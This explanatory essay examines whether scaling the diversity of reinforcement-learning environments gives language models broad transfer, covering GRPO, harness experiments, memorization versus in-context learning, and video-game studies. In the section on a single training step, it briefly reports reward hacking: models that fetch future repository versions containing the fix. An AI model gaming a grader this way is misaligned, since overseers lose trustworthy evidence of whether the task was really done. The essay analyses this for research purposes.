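# Scaling the diversity of reinforcement-learning environments as a route to broad transfer

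## What an environment is and what it means for training to transfer

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI laboratories put their language models through a long stage of reinforcement learning after the initial training on text. The models repair code, fill in spreadsheets, search copies of commercial websites and solve puzzles. Each task takes place in a simulated setting called an environment, and the laboratories keep building and buying more environments.

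People disagree about whether training on a wide variety of environments will lead to broad transfer. With enough different environments, existing learning algorithms might produce a generally competent model that can do work it wasn't trained on. Alternatively, the need for so many environments might be a sign that the models generalize poorly, since a model that transferred its skills well would not need to practice so many of them separately.

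### One training step

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies for the research group Epoch AI. They describe an environment as the actions a model can take plus the context that determines what those actions do, such as files, system settings and the state of a simulated application. A task sets one goal inside the environment, with a particular starting state and a grader, which may be a test suite, some other program or a second model. The industry uses these words loosely. Some people call a single container with one task an environment, and others use the word for a collection of containers with many tasks.

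One example of an environment is a code repository frozen at a moment when one of its tests fails, together with an operating system and tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The task is to fix the bug, and the grader runs the tests. The usual rule is that a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes this rule as applied in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. The reward is called verifiable because a computer can calculate it without anyone reading the code.

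The step starts with a prompt that describes the bug. The model writes text, and when the text contains a command, the harness runs it in the repository and adds the output to the model's input. (A harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, is the software that supplies a model's tools, manages its context and runs its actions.) The model reads the output and writes again, continuing until it reports that the task is done or reaches its limit. This is one rollout, which the grader scores 1 or 0. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a second rollout from the same starting state goes differently. The training system collects a group of rollouts before it updates the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour.

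A common rule for turning the group's scores into a weight update comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The older method that it modifies trains a second network, typically of comparable size, to predict how well an attempt should go. GRPO saves that expense by using the other attempts as the yardstick. If attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ receives reward $r_i$, its advantage is

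$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model tries to fix the bug eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. For pass-or-fail rewards with $k$ passes in $G$ attempts, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is $\sqrt{12}/8 \approx 0.43$ here. Each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the text of the two successes more probable and that of the six failures less probable, in proportion to these advantages.

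In the basic version of the method, every token (word fragment) in an attempt receives the same advantage, so an insightful diagnosis and a needless directory listing get equal credit if they occur in the same successful attempt. The formula strengthens whatever distinguished successful attempts from failed ones, whether or not it is a general skill. That could be a habit that is useful anywhere, such as reproducing a bug before editing the code, or knowledge of where this one project keeps its settings. It could also be reward hacking. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees describes models that look up future versions of the repository, where the fix already exists.

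If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the weights do not change. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with pass-or-fail rewards, the update on a task equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average direction of the successes and that of the failures. The standard deviation is 0.5 when the group splits evenly, 0.43 with two passes in eight, 0.33 with one, and zero when the group is unanimous. A model that solves a task with probability $p$ produces a unanimous group with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $G$ is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, that is about 10% for a task it solves a quarter of the time and about 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. Across 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve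 rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44%.

Training teams therefore discard these groups. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps sampling until the batch contains only tasks with mixed results. Adding this filter, the last of several changes, raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. But the supply of mixed tasks shrinks as the model improves, and the proportion of fully solved problems rose throughout *DAPO*'s training. Barber and Denain heard similar views from people who build tasks. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, and one suggestion was to retire a task at around 70%.

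Some of the demand for new tasks would exist even if models generalized very well, because under this update rule a model learns nothing from a task it always solves. This explains a demand for harder tasks, but not for tasks of a different kind.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports training steps of 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts each, or about 25,000 rollouts and roughly three billion tokens per step. For the larger of its two models, generating the rollouts took 43.8% of the compute, updating the weights took 43.5%, and grading took the rest. A single run mixes coding, general office work, visual tasks and cybersecurity, so all four update the same weights.

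### What people mean by scaling environments

*Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts everything outside the agent as environment, so harder tasks, more realistic observations and more detailed feedback all qualify as "environment scaling". This definition is reasonable for organizing a survey, but it makes it hard to test whether more diverse environments lead to broad transfer. A laboratory could report that scaling environments improved its model when it had only added more bugs to fix in the same repository.

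*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter definitions. An environment is an executable set of rules that specifies the possible states, the available actions, how actions change the state, what the agent observes and what feedback it receives. A task is a goal with constraints, initial conditions and a verifier, and it does not change those rules. The paper then classifies projects by whether they mainly add rollouts, tasks or environments. The table also includes harnesses.

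| What grows | What stays fixed | In the repository example |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | The tasks and the rules | Sixty-four attempts at the same bug in place of eight |
| Tasks | The rules | Two hundred more bugs and feature requests in the same repository |
| Environments | Neither the rules nor the tasks | A project with another language and build system, or a simulated accounting program |
| Harnesses | The task and the world beneath it | The same bug, with renamed tools and a shorter record of earlier steps |

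Counting environments is hard because it requires deciding when two of them are different. Zhang and colleagues propose running the same probing policies in both, recording the observations, actions and feedback, and measuring the distance between the environments as the largest difference between the two distributions of records. If the distance is zero, the environments are the same to the agent even if their hidden code differs, so rewriting a simulated shop's database in another programming language does not create a new environment. But any visible change, even a new shop name, makes the distance positive, and the definition sets no threshold for a meaningful difference.

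Barber and Denain report that a coding environment commonly contains only one task, while a spreadsheet clone may contain hundreds. A vendor with a thousand coding environments may therefore be selling a thousand Python repositories, all opened through the same terminal and scored by the same kind of test run. Under the rule-set definition, these look more like a thousand tasks than a thousand environments.

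The classifications differ in how they treat harnesses. Zhang and colleagues would count a changed set of tools as a new environment, since the available actions differ. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, treat the harness as a separate dimension, and their experiment gives good reason to do so. They split a harness into five components (system prompt, tool interface, observations, context management and workflow) and wrote three versions of each, which gives 243 combinations. They trained a small open model in 18 of these and tested it in 18 others, while the pool of training tasks stayed the same.

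On the main benchmark, the untrained model averaged 18.1% across the unseen harnesses. Training with GRPO in a single harness raised that to 37.3%, and training in 18 raised it to 52.8%. This is a fairly easy test of transfer, because the unseen harnesses recombine components that had each appeared in training. In Claude Code, a harness from outside the experimental design, the corresponding scores were 33.9%, 39.0% and 45.4%, so training in 18 harnesses still beat training in one, but by less. Changing only the harness raised the untrained model's score from 18.1% to 33.9% on the same tasks. A low score in a new environment can therefore reflect unfamiliar tools as much as missing skill, and an experiment that changes both the tools and the skills required cannot separate the two causes.

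### A ladder of transfer

Transfer means improvement on tasks that were not part of training, caused by training on others. It comes in very different sizes, and a claim that a model "generalizes" says little until one knows how far the test was from the training. A rough ladder, for a model that has practised on the repository:

1. A new instance of a trained task. The same sort of bug turns up in another function.
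2. A new task in a trained environment. The model has only repaired bugs in this repository and must now add a feature, with the same tools and tests.
3. A new environment in a trained domain. The project uses another programming language, another build system and another way of running tests.
4. A new domain. The model has trained on software and must reconcile a company's accounts.
5. Work with no automatic grader. Someone asks whether the project should be rewritten from scratch, and no test suite can say.

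These levels are unevenly spaced, and some cases fall between them. For example, a second Python repository with the same tools is more than a new task but less than a new environment. Papers also use their own labels. *DeepSeekMath* applied reinforcement learning to English problems in the style of two mathematics benchmarks, then called every other benchmark out-of-domain, including sets of Chinese mathematics problems. On one of the Chinese sets, the score rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. The model did improve on material absent from the reinforcement learning, but mathematics in another language is a small change, and the earlier supervised training had included Chinese school problems.

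Work without an automatic grader differs in kind from the other rungs, and it can be close to the training domain. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees points out that many solutions can pass the same unit tests while some are better designed, a difference that a pass-or-fail grader cannot detect. For work further from that domain, Anthropic observes that experts may disagree on whether a piece of research is comprehensive. When no program can score the work, a laboratory cannot train on it with a verifiable reward, so competence has to come from transfer or a weaker training signal. The set of gradable tasks does expand, however. *MiMo-V2.6* uses model-based graders that compare the attempts in a group with one another, and it reports gains on web development, which has no clean test of quality.

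### The generalization gap, and transfer against coverage

The generalization gap is the difference between performance on the training tasks and performance on held-out ones:

$$\text{gap} = \text{score}_{\text{training}} - \text{score}_{\text{held-out}}$$

A wide gap between a model's scores on training tasks and on held-out environments does not refute a claim of transfer. Suppose two models both score 45% on some held-out environments before training. Afterwards, model A scores 90% on its training tasks and 60% on the held-out environments, while model B scores 55% and 50%. A's gap is 30 points and B's is 5, but A improved by 15 points on the held-out environments and B by only 5. A is better for anyone who wants the work done, though *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a reason why someone might still choose B, whose performance in a new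 setting is less likely to fall far below what training suggested.

The other way to make a model broadly capable is coverage, which means training it directly on each skill or domain without relying on transfer. A model with wide coverage can look just like one that generalizes well, and the difference only shows on tasks that its training left out.

*OpenForgeRL* (2026) gives a small example, with harnesses in place of skills. A model trained only in a harness called ZeroClaw gained 13.5 points there over the untrained model. It also gained 4.6 points through transfer in Codex, a harness it had never used. A second model, trained on the same tasks in three harnesses including Codex, gained 20.3 points in Codex. Much of the additional gain presumably comes from coverage, though the comparison doesn't rule out some help from the other two harnesses.

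Training and held-out environments are harder to separate with thousands of environments than with three harnesses, because a larger collection is more likely to contain a close relative of any held-out environment. A held-out score could therefore rise because the model has learned to handle new situations, or because fewer situations are still new to it.

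## Why varied training could produce a general learner

There are three main reasons to expect that training in many environments will help a model in new ones. Variety can make shortcuts fail, so that only more general solutions keep earning reward. It can also reward a model for working out an environment's rules while acting in it. Finally, environments that look unrelated may require the same skills, such as planning, checking and recovering from errors. An invented example, small enough to calculate by hand, shows how shortcuts and searching compete during training.

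### A box with ten buttons

A room contains a box with ten buttons. One button gives a reward of 1 each time the model presses it, and the other nine give none. An episode lasts 20 presses. Each training room has its own wall colour, and the model visits the same rooms repeatedly, so the colour identifies the rewarded button.

A memorizer stores a table of colours and buttons. In a training room, it presses the right button from the start and earns a reward of 20. In a new room whose colour is in the table but whose rewarded button is unrelated to that entry, it presses the remembered button 20 times. That button gives a reward in one out of ten such rooms, so the memorizer earns an average of 20 × 1/10 = 2.

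A searcher ignores the colour, tries each button in turn and keeps pressing the one that gives a reward. If the rewarded button is the $k$-th one it tries, its total reward is $21-k$. Since $k$ is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, its average reward is 21 − 5.5 = 15.5 in both training and new rooms.

Memorizing scores 20 in training and searching scores 15.5, so a procedure that strengthens high-scoring behaviour will favour memorizing as long as the table fits in the model. But the table grows with every room, while the search rule stays the same size. If the model can store a fraction $s$ of its training rooms, memorizing averages $2 + 18s$ over all of them, which is less than 15.5 when $s$ is below three quarters. A model with space for 1,000 rooms would therefore score higher by searching once it trained on more than about 1,333. The same update rule would then favour searching,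 which also works in new rooms.

Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after the release of GPT-3 in 2020, gives essentially this account of large networks trained on text. The parts of a network that memorize pieces of the data form fastest and do well early in training. If the data is varied enough, they would have to become enormous to keep doing well, and parts that compute the answer outperform them.

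The example leaves out a policy that beats both the memorizer and the searcher. A model could press the remembered button first and search only if that fails, which would earn 20 in training rooms and 15.5 in new ones. But the remembered button always works in training, so the model never gets to the search and no reward shapes it. Under GRPO, a group of attempts that all earn 20 produces no update. This changes if the colour is sometimes wrong during training. If it's right in 90% of rooms, a model that always follows the colour averages 18, while one that tries the colour's button first and then searches averages 19.5, so training now rewards searching.

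So the number of rooms matters less than whether they break the link between the cue and the answer. If a million rooms all followed one colour code, with red always meaning the third button, the shortcut would always work, and the model would need to store only ten lines. A vendor's thousand Python repositories may have the same weakness. The code varies a lot, but if a passing test run always counts as success, the model can't learn from training that "the tests pass" and "the work is done" are different things.

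The searcher earns 4.5 less than the memorizer in familiar rooms. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off in research on randomized simulators, where agents trained across a range of related environments transfer better to very similar ones but often act suboptimally in any individual one. The paper favours giving the agent explicit information about its environment. For the box, that could be a label naming the rewarded button, which would bring the score back to 20.

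### Working out the rules during the episode

The searcher learns which button gives a reward without any change to its weights. This is in-context learning, in which a model adapts within a session by using the information in its input. Meta-learning is training across many tasks so that a model acquires such an ability. Training adjusts the weights slowly over thousands of episodes, and the model then uses the finished weights to learn quickly within each new episode.

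*Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formalizes the setting with a policy that chooses each action from the current state and a growing record of past states, actions and rewards. If $p(E)$ is the distribution of training environments, $h_t$ is everything the model has observed up to step $t$, and an episode has $H$ steps, the meta-learning objective is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{E\sim p(E)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t).$$

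The model acts in a randomly drawn environment without being told which one it is. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximize its total reward, averaged over environments.

The best policy under this objective behaves like Bayesian inference. Two environments that would have produced the same history look identical to the model, so it has to choose one action for both. It does best on average by weighting each environment by its probability given the history:

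$$p(E\mid h_t)\;\propto\; p(E)\prod_{i<t} p(o_{i+1},r_i\mid h_i,a_i,E).$$

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model is in a particular environment. This probability is proportional to how common the environment is in training, multiplied by the probability that it would have responded to the model's actions with the observations and rewards the model received. The network need not contain this formula. Training pushes it towards policies that earn more reward, and a policy that acts as if it had done the calculation earns the highest average reward.

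Each of the ten buttons in the box starts with a 1/10 probability of being the one that gives a reward. After three failed presses, those three have probability zero and the other seven have 1/7 each. After a success, the button just pressed has probability 1. The best policy is to try untested buttons until one gives a reward, then keep pressing it. Wall colour is also evidence, and the optimal policy weights it according to its reliability in training.

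A failed press rules out a button, but this helps only if enough presses remain to use the information. With one press per episode, searching is pointless because every guess has an expected reward of 0.1. The box also gives a reward after every press, whereas a coding environment usually scores the attempt at the end, so the model has to infer the rules from error messages and command output along the way. If an environment gives no informative feedback before the end, a model can't improve within the episode, and training can't reward it for trying.

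There is good evidence that the effect exists in simple settings. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that improve on new tasks as the record of the session grows, with all weights frozen. It also reports that an earlier algorithm, RL², succeeded on multi-armed bandits, a standard class of problems that includes the button box. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, whose team found meta-learning without looking for it. He considers it unavoidable when reinforcement learning trains a system with memory on "a series of interrelated tasks". The relation between tasks matters because if exploring one environment teaches nothing about how to explore the next, there is nothing to learn across them.

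Zhang and colleagues apply the argument to language-model agents. When tools, dynamics and feedback all change between environments, a fixed strategy stops working, and the agent has to infer each environment's rules by interacting with it. Theirs is a position paper, and it does not measure how strong this pressure is for a large model.

### Skills that environments share

Fixing a bug, reconciling accounts and finding a product on a shopping site have little content in common, but a model may do better at all three if it plans before acting, rereads the result of each step and changes course after an error. In a mixed training run, every environment updates the same weights. They all reinforce a habit that raises the success rate everywhere, while knowledge of one program's menus is reinforced only in that program. The shared habits should therefore develop early and be available in new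 environments where they help.

In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) work out an exact version of this for a very simple model. It has a single layer of simplified attention, the operation that transformers, the networks behind current language models, use to combine parts of their input. The model sees example inputs with their outputs, then predicts the output for the next input. In each task, a hidden vector of weights determines how inputs map to outputs. The model trains on two families of tasks. Within each family, the hidden vectors vary along a limited number of directions, and the two families share some of these directions.

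Early in training, the model's knowledge of the shared directions grows at twice the relative rate of its knowledge of the others, because both families contribute to it. The model learns the shared part first and then quickly learns the individual parts. This takes less time overall than training on one undivided family that covers the same directions. The speed-up disappears when the two families share nothing. The error of a small GPT-2-style transformer also fell sooner when it was trained on several kinds of regression together than when it was trained on each kind alone.

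These results concern how fast a model learns the tasks it is trained on. For a skill to transfer to a new environment, it must involve the same computation there, and skills that share a name may not. For example, a model can check a program by running it, but to check a draft agreement it must judge how the other party will read it, and practice at running tests may not help much with that. Similarly, a model can undo almost anything in a repository, so training it to recover from errors there could strengthen a habit of acting first and repairing later. That would be a bad habit when emailing clients, because a sent email usually can't be undone.

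### When memorizing gives way to learning

Researchers have watched networks move from memorizing to general learning in experiments where they control the exact number of tasks. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) used linear regression because the best possible memorizing and general answers can both be calculated. Each task was a hidden vector of eight numbers. A transformer saw up to 16 noisy examples from a task and predicted each output in turn. The researchers trained on fixed sets of different sizes, up to about a million vectors, and tested on new vectors from the same normal distribution.

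The best memorizing method knows all the training vectors and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples so far. The best general method is ridge regression, a classical formula that allows for any vector from the distribution:

$$\hat{w}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where $X$ holds the inputs seen so far, $y$ the outputs, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $I$ the identity matrix. The formula makes no reference to the training vectors.

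With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error closely followed that of the memorizing method, and it did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. A sharper change came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, more examples from the same tasks generally made the model more like the memorizer, while above it they made the model more like ridge regression, even though the list of tasks was still finite. If something similar holds for agents, extra rollouts could make transfer worse in a narrow set of environments and better in a broad enough one.

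The threshold number of training tasks only doubled each time the vector length did, even though the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with length. It was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks for vectors of 8, 16 and 32 numbers. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to avoid covering every domain.

The experiment also shows that the Bayesian argument is incomplete. When the list of training tasks is finite, the memorizing policy is optimal for the training objective. Raventós and colleagues' transformer solved new tasks because it did not fully minimize its training error. The meta-learning objective alone therefore doesn't explain generalization from a finite collection, and something in the network or the training process must favour the simpler rule. The researchers suspect implicit regularization, a pressure against complicated solutions. Consistent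 with this, the threshold fell when they added weight decay, an explicit penalty on large weights, though the model's predictions also got worse. The threshold rose when they made a small transformer deeper or wider, presumably because a larger model can memorize more. Widening their larger model didn't raise it, so it's unclear whether frontier models would need more variety because of their size.

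Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, found a similar change with images. They made each task from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels with a random linear transformation and shuffling the labels. A plain network that saw one image at a time could fit a number of tasks proportional to its size, much like a lookup table. A transformer that saw a sequence of labelled images could do better by learning from the sequence, but it did so on new tasks only after training on at least $2^{13}$ = 8,192 tasks.

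As the number of training tasks increased, the transformer's behaviour went through three phases. With few tasks, it memorized them and did not improve within a sequence. With more, it used the early images to identify which training task it was in, so it improved only on those tasks. With many, it learned unseen tasks from the examples, including tasks built from Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing. The middle phase is easy to mistake for general learning, because a model that recognizes a familiar environment from its first few observations also improves during the episode.

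After 99 labelled examples, the transformer classified 73.7% of MNIST images and 62.2% of Fashion-MNIST images correctly. Its accuracy was only 19.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, and 14.6% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where guessing gives 10%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to about 45% when the transformer received features from a network already trained on a large photo collection. The general procedure worked much better when combined with relevant knowledge. Language models gain a great deal of such knowledge from their initial training on text, which makes them better candidates for this kind of transfer than networks trained from scratch.

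Training could also stall. In one run the error barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then fell sharply, and adding tasks lengthened the plateau. Kirsch and colleagues removed the plateau by using one fixed labelling in part of every batch, which gave the model something easy to learn first. If training on varied environments stalls in the same way, a laboratory that added many environments and saw no transfer might have too little variety, or it might have stopped training too early.

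*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift from memorizing to generalizing in several settings, including regression and a task about drawing balls from urns, so the effect is robust. But the number of tasks at which the shift occurs is a poor guide to how many environments a laboratory needs, because every task in these experiments was drawn independently from one formula, whereas a vendor's collection may consist largely of near-copies.

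### What a finite collection leaves uncertain

Even when the test environments come from the same source as the training ones, doing as well as possible in training can be the wrong goal. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, illustrate this with a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map, or peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. If it then reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek, even though peeking was never the best choice in any training zoo.

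The researchers tested the idea with an image-labelling game that resembles the button box. The agent guesses the label of a picture, loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. A standard algorithm learned to give one fixed answer per picture. When it mislabelled a new picture, it repeated the same wrong answer at every step. The researchers compared this agent with one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked through the labels from most to least likely. All three performed equally well in training, so the training score gave no reason to prefer the two that could recover from a mistake, though both did better on new pictures.

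The general point concerns what an agent can observe. Reinforcement-learning theory usually models an environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the current state contains everything relevant to the next decision. If the agent cannot see part of the state, the problem is a partially observed MDP, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues show that limited training turns a fully visible problem into a partially observed one. The agent has evidence $\mathcal{D}$ from its training environments, and many possible worlds $\mathcal{M}$ fit that evidence but differ in places it hasn't been. Which of them is real is a hidden fact. They call the result an epistemic POMDP, since the hidden part comes from the agent's limited knowledge. In it, each episode begins with a random draw from the worlds that fit the evidence, and the return $J$ of a policy $\pi$ satisfies

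$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim p(\mathcal{M})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\mid \mathcal{D}\right].$$

The right-hand side is the expected return at test time. An optimal policy for the epistemic POMDP is therefore the best possible for generalization. It generally has to adapt during the episode, because each observation gives information about which world is real. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy with the highest reward in any single candidate world can do arbitrarily worse on average than this optimum.

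Language models have an advantage over the agent in the labelling game because their input contains their earlier attempts. But they still have to learn to use that record of failures. A model trained mostly on environments it has already mastered gets little practice at detecting that its first attempt was wrong. Ghosh and colleagues' remedy was to train four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalize disagreement between them, which improved test scores in three of four games from the Procgen benchmark.

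The equation holds only if the real world is a draw from the prior $p(\mathcal{M})$. That is a reasonable assumption for a game with randomly generated levels, but it needs justification for a model that is trained in simulated offices and then used in a real one.

### Beyond the training distribution

Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood of the evidence by the prior probability $p(E)$, so if a kind of environment has probability zero in training, no amount of evidence can raise its probability above zero. An ideal Bayesian agent placed in such an environment will keep interpreting what it sees as some familiar environment.

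Varied training can teach a learner to ignore cues that later prove useful. In the button-box example, suppose the writing on the box meant nothing in any training room, so the searcher learned to ignore it. In a new room, one button gives reward and another, marked with a warning, ends the episode. Someone who reads the warning has nine buttons to search and averages a reward of 16. The searcher tries the buttons in its usual order, presses the marked button before the rewarded one half the time, and averages about 8.7.

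Real networks sometimes generalize further than an ideal Bayesian learner would. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on regression tasks whose hidden vectors all pointed within a certain angle of a fixed direction, then tested them on vectors pointing in any direction. When the angle was below about 120°, the models did well only on the region they had trained on. Above that, they did equally well everywhere, including on vectors pointing almost directly away from the centre of the training region. The threshold was about 135° when the examples contained noise. The optimal Bayesian method for the training region can't generalize this way, because its estimate never leaves that region.

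The researchers varied both the number of tasks and the angle across 480 models. With too few tasks, the models memorized. With many similar tasks, they learned new tasks within the region, and with many dissimilar tasks, they also learned tasks outside it. Adding tasks therefore has a different effect from making them more dissimilar, which supports the distinction between scaling tasks and scaling environments.

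However, this generalization is narrower than the 120° angle suggests. Goddard and colleagues worked mainly in ten dimensions, where about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of a given direction. In three dimensions, where they found about the same threshold, 75% do. Full generalization thus appeared only after training had covered most of the space. Weaker transfer began earlier, at around 45°, a region that contains less than 1% of directions in ten dimensions. The researchers also point to other experiments in which transformers, even after diverse training, largely failed on kinds of input-output relationships that were absent from training.

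Kwon and colleagues prove where the limit lies in their simplified model. With long enough prompts, it handles any task whose hidden vector is a combination of directions from training, including combinations that never occurred there. Outside those directions, the expected squared error is

$$q\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2,$$

where $q$ is the number of trained directions, $\theta$ is the angle between the test tasks and the trained space, and $\sigma^2$ is unavoidable noise. A model that ignored the examples and always predicted zero would have an error of $q+\sigma^2$. At 30° the trained model has a quarter of that avoidable error, and at 90° it has all of it, so its training is worth nothing. A small GPT-2-style transformer followed the same pattern.

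This partly explains why some kinds of novelty are easier than others. A new combination of familiar parts can lie within the trained space, but a new part lies outside it. Having every part somewhere in training was still not enough for the full transformers that Goddard and colleagues tested. When trained on the narrowest region, these models failed outside it, even though that region contains enough directions to build every other vector.

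*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) gives a more general guarantee. Performance on a new distribution of tasks drops by at most a multiple of that distribution's distance from the training distribution. This distance is a version of the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another. This guarantees a small drop when the distributions are close, but when they are far apart, the model could either succeed or fail.

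Applying such a bound requires knowing the distance from a collection of office programs to, for example, an election campaign. Zhang and colleagues' behavioural distance requires running the same probing policies in both environments, but nobody can rerun an election with a different policy, and the two have no common set of actions. The meta-learning objective is well defined for a distribution that includes both, such as all paid work. But a laboratory can only draw training environments from the part it can simulate and grade, and training on that part optimizes for a different distribution. The mathematics doesn't establish that office software and elections belong to one family. They may have enough structure in common for skills to carry over, especially in a model already trained on a lot of text about elections, but that is an empirical claim about the two kinds of work.

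## What video-game agents showed about the number of training worlds

Video games let researchers count training worlds exactly, because a program can generate as many levels as an experiment needs. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used such generators to measure how much variety an agent needs to handle levels it has never played. Even in simple games, agents needed from a few thousand to about a hundred thousand training levels.

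### CoinRun and Procgen, 2018 to 2020

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character has to reach a coin at the far end of a level without touching an obstacle. The only reward is for reaching the coin. A generator builds each level from a number called a seed, picking a difficulty from 1 to 3 that influences the number of sections, their length and height, and the frequency of obstacles. The same seed always gives the same level, and there are $2^{32}$ seeds, so the researchers could train an agent on a fixed set of levels and test it on others from the same generator.

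They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, plus one agent that got a new level in every episode. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps. The agent that always got new levels played about two million of them, which suggests that an agent with 100 levels played each one roughly 20,000 times, and an agent with 4,000 levels played each one about 500 times. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by two networks, one with three image-processing layers and a deeper one.

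| Training levels | Three layers, training levels | Three layers, new levels | Deeper, training levels | Deeper, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

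The deeper network needed 4,000 training levels to bring the generalization gap below two points, while the three-layer network needed 16,000. To solve about 84% of new levels, the deeper network needed 1,000 training levels and the three-layer network needed 8,000. The deeper network had no advantage when trained on only 100 levels.

The number of levels needed to close the gap also depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes, where the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch around it and has to remember where it has been, the gap was still about 12 points with 16,000 mazes. It fell to one point at 64,000 and disappeared at 128,000.

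In a harder version of CoinRun, with coins scattered over many platforms, an agent trained on 6,400 levels scored almost as well on new levels (11.4) as on training levels (11.7). Its score on new levels kept rising with more training levels, reaching 15.2 at 409,600, so more variety can keep helping after the gap between training and new levels has nearly closed. The training score also rose over this range, which would be surprising if variety helped only by preventing memorization. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this rise to an implicit curriculum, in which a larger set gives the agent more chances to learn skills that also help it on other training levels.

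In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the work to a collection of 16 games called Procgen. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents strongly overfitted the small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. Making the network two or four times as wide, which multiplies its parameters by about four or sixteen, sped up learning and improved performance on new levels.

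Procgen also gives an extreme example of the curriculum effect. In eight of the games, the researchers trained agents on a single hard level. After 200 million steps the average reward was still zero, because random play almost never reached the goal, leaving no success to reinforce. GRPO has the same problem when every attempt in a group fails. Part of the benefit of a varied collection is therefore that some of its tasks are easy enough to learn from, and a laboratory could get this benefit by choosing easier tasks of a kind it already has.

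Another experiment used a fixed order of levels, as many older Atari benchmarks effectively do. The agent began each episode at the first level and moved on only when it succeeded. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### XLand, 2021

In CoinRun, the agent's goal is always to reach the coin. In July 2021, DeepMind published *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), which describes agents trained in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional space where the goal changes too. Each XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of co-players.

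The world is a grid of floor tiles at different heights, connected by ramps and scattered with coloured cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. A nine-by-nine grid allows more than $10^{16}$ layouts. The game gives each player a goal made from about 200 simple relations, such as "the purple sphere is near the black cube". In hide and seek, for example, the seeker earns reward while it sees the hider, and the hider earns reward while it is unseen. A goal can have up to three alternatives, each combining up to three relations, which allows more than $10^{37}$ two-player games. The co-players are simple scripted policies and agents from earlier rounds of training. An agent receives its goal and a first-person view but not its reward, so it has to judge from what it sees whether it has succeeded.

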